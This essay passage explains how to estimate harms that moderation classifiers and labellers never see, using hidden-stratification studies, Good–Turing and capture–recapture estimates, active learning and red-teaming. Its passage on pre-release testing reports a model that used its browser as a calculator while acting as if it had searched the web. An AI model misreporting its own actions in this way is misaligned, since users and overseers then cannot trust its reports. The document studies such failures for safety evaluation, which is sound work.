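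A hidden subtype is harder to notice because the category's overall recall can still be high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a model that found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). Even if the model had missed all 38, its overall recall could have been 94%.

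They also studied a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already treated. Similarly, most labelled grooming cases might come from conversations that had already become explicit, although a platform most needs to catch the earlier ones.

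The hidden subtypes in these medical examples at least had labels for the main category, but a subtype of harm may not have even those. If 100 of the 1,000 self-harm messages use slang that neither the moderators nor the classifier recognise, measured recall is at best 500 out of 900, or 0.56, instead of the true 0.50.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found hidden subtypes in three ways, including two that relied on a radiologist. In one, a radiologist labelled examples using a list of subtypes drawn up in advance, which works only for subtypes that someone has thought of. In another, a radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. In moderation, reviewing mistakes would overlook any harmful message that has no label and no flag, because the records count it as a correct decision.

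Their third approach used an algorithm to group similar images, then compared error rates between groups. For collapsed lungs, 17% of images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the approach didn't separate the known subtypes. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages results from several random starting points to make this kind of search more reliable.

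Finding a subtype doesn't always let a developer fix the classifier. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes subtypes that a model classifies poorly because they are rare from those that are inherently hard to recognise. Subtype labels can help fix errors on the rare subtypes but not on the inherently hard ones.

If a harm isn't in the policy, labellers who check only the listed categories will miss it, however many examples they label and even if the sample is random. For example, they might mark a message promoting gambling to children as harmless because no category covers it. They need an option such as "harmful in some other way", with space to describe what they saw.

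### Estimating the share of harm that is of unseen types

An evaluator can estimate how much harm belongs to types that haven't turned up yet. Suppose labellers find $n$ harmful messages in a random sample and sort them into types. If $f_1$ is the number of types that occur exactly once, then

$$\text{estimated share of harm in unseen types} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If a sample yields 200 harmful messages and 12 harm types occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 6% (12/200) of harmful messages belong to types that aren't in the sample. On a platform with 11,000 harmful messages a week, that would be about 660 messages a week.

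I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, report that Good later forgot Turing's explanation of why it works. One simple explanation comes from checking whether each of the 200 messages has a type that appears among the other 199. Exactly 12 don't, so 6% of the messages would have been of a new type to someone who had seen all the others. The estimate is slightly too high on average, because it applies to a sample of 199 rather than 200.

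With 200 harmful messages, the estimate is rough. If $f_2$ is the number of types that occur exactly twice, one of the 95% confidence intervals that Chang and colleagues compare is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} \pm \frac{1.96\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{n}.$$

If eight types occur twice, the interval runs from about 1% to 11%. This formula is an approximation for large samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any mix of types, but with 200 messages its margin is 36 percentage points. To find even 200 harmful messages at the running example's prevalence of 1.1%, labellers would have to check about 18,000 random messages.

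### What the estimate assumes

The 200 messages must be independent random draws from all harmful messages. If an evaluator samples whole conversations, a type that occurs in only one conversation may appear several times, which makes the estimate too low. Curated test sets are also unsuitable. A set with 100 examples of every type has no types that occur once, so the estimate would be 0%, while a set with one example of each type would give 100%.

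Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) make a similar point about software bugs in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. An estimate based on reports from a random sample of users describes what the next user will encounter, while one based on reports from a program that tries random inputs describes what that program will find next. Similarly, an estimate from a review queue applies only to the queue.

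The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides harm into types. If a reviewer grouped the 12 unique messages into six pairs, the estimate would fall from 6% to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases as separate types makes the estimate too high. The effect can be large. When Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided data from wearable sensors very finely in *Blind-Spot Mass*, about 95% of it belonged to types with fewer than five examples. An evaluator should therefore write the rules for grouping messages before looking at the sample.

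Finally, the estimate covers an unfamiliar harm only if labellers would recognise it as harmful. Coded messages that every labeller considers innocent never enter the 200, so the 6% doesn't include them. The estimate also doesn't show whether the unseen 6% is one type or a hundred, or how serious the harm is.

### Recent uses on AI failures

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to decide when a developer can stop testing. A developer who recalculates an ordinary confidence limit after every test and stops once it is low enough may stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues' upper limit has at least a 95% chance of being correct throughout testing, so the developer can check it as often as they like.

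The researchers tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model described the failures, and the researchers grouped them into 538 types. As they drew more sessions, the chance that the next one would contain an unseen type of failure fell from about 15% to below 10%. On average, it took 3,045 sessions for the upper limit on this chance to fall below 10%. Using a cheap automated labeller with occasional checks reduced the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but increased the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

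The version that requires less checking works only if every failure has some chance of being checked, so it has the same zero-propensity problem. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

OpenAI researchers estimated an upper limit on how often any single unknown type of misbehaviour could occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for new types in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses from GPT-5.4, and it found none. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the system would notice any type that occurred at least ten times. Under these assumptions, they could conclude with 95% confidence that no new type occurred in more than about one response in 35,000.

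The assumption about the system's sensitivity is doubtful because it rests on one fairly common behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. In a retrospective test, the system would have found this behaviour before release. The limit also applies to each type separately, so ten types just below it could together affect one response in 3,500.

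Capture–recapture, a related method, estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. If one reviewer finds 60 harmful messages, another finds 50, and 30 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. The reviewers found 80 different messages, so they missed about 20. This simple calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that each message is equally easy to find. If both reviewers overlook messages that use the same slang, the estimate leaves those messages out. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to AI agents' actions, using synthetic data.

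The Good–Turing estimate can also be too low in any one sample, because Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's "upper bound" holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true figure in 43% of samples.

### Ways to find unknown harms

The table compares four ways to look for harm that has no labels.

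| Method | What it can establish | Effect of adding its examples to a test set |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended review of a random sample | A rate | None, if the evaluator keeps the sampling weights |
| Active learning | A minimum number of harmful messages | Too many examples that the model suspects or finds uncertain |
| Search near known cases | A minimum number of harmful messages | Too many examples that resemble known harm |
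| Expert adversarial testing | That a failure is possible | Too many examples that defeat the tested classifier |

**Open-ended review** is the only one of the four that gives a rate without further work, but it usually misses very rare harm. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. The sample also has to match real use. Before release, they estimated rates by having the new model answer real users' earlier messages. They predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the simulation didn't match the real environment closely enough.

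**Active learning** uses a model to choose which examples people label next. For its 2022 classifier, OpenAI labelled a mix of random prompts, prompts that the current model scored as likely to be harmful, and prompts with scores near 0.5. It then retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process. In a test, about 40% of the prompts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For self-harm, the figures were 1.85% and 0.09%, so a batch of 2,000 would contain about 37 self-harm prompts instead of about two.

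Those 37 would show only that the pool of 500,000 prompts contained at least 37 about self-harm. The rate among random prompts implies that it contained about 450. An evaluator could estimate the pool's rate from the whole batch only if they knew each prompt's probability of being selected, as in stratified sampling.

Active learning also needs a model that can already detect the harm to some extent. For self-harm, OpenAI's researchers started with examples written by GPT-3, and for other rare categories they had it write variations on real examples. Such examples are useful for training, but a test on them measures how well the classifier recognises GPT-3's writing. Neither approach would reveal a harm that nobody had thought of.

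**Searching near known cases**, as in the Bluesky audit, can reveal a new subtype only if it resembles something moderators have already labelled.

**Expert adversarial testing**, or red-teaming, can find failures that are absent from both the labels and recent traffic. Before OpenAI released new models, its testers found that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. But a list of failures has no denominator, so it doesn't show how often they happen. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that red-teamers aim to cover the whole range of possible harms but lack a coherent theoretical foundation. Finding nothing new is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on who the experts were and how long they tried.

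### Adding what they find to a test set

Suppose a test set has 100 randomly sampled self-harm messages, and the old and new classifiers each catch 50. If experts then add 50 messages that the old classifier misses, its measured recall falls to 0.33. If the new classifier catches half the added messages, its measured recall stays at 0.50, so it looks much better although the two have the same recall on the random sample. Adding 50 messages that the old classifier had scored highly would instead raise the old classifier's measured recall to 0.67.

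Williams and colleagues found that tests built from past failures can also mislead about whether a problem is growing. They compared successive GPT-5 models on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of harmful output changed by at least half, results on these prompts predicted the direction correctly seven times, while answers to a random sample of real conversations predicted it correctly 12 times. For extremist content, none of the models failed on these prompts, although the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

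An evaluator should therefore keep these examples in a separate test and use them to write a definition of the new harm. Labellers can then recheck a random sample against that definition. If an expert discovered the gambling messages in the earlier example, labellers who rechecked 18,000 random messages would find about 90 of them, enough to estimate their prevalence to within about 20%.
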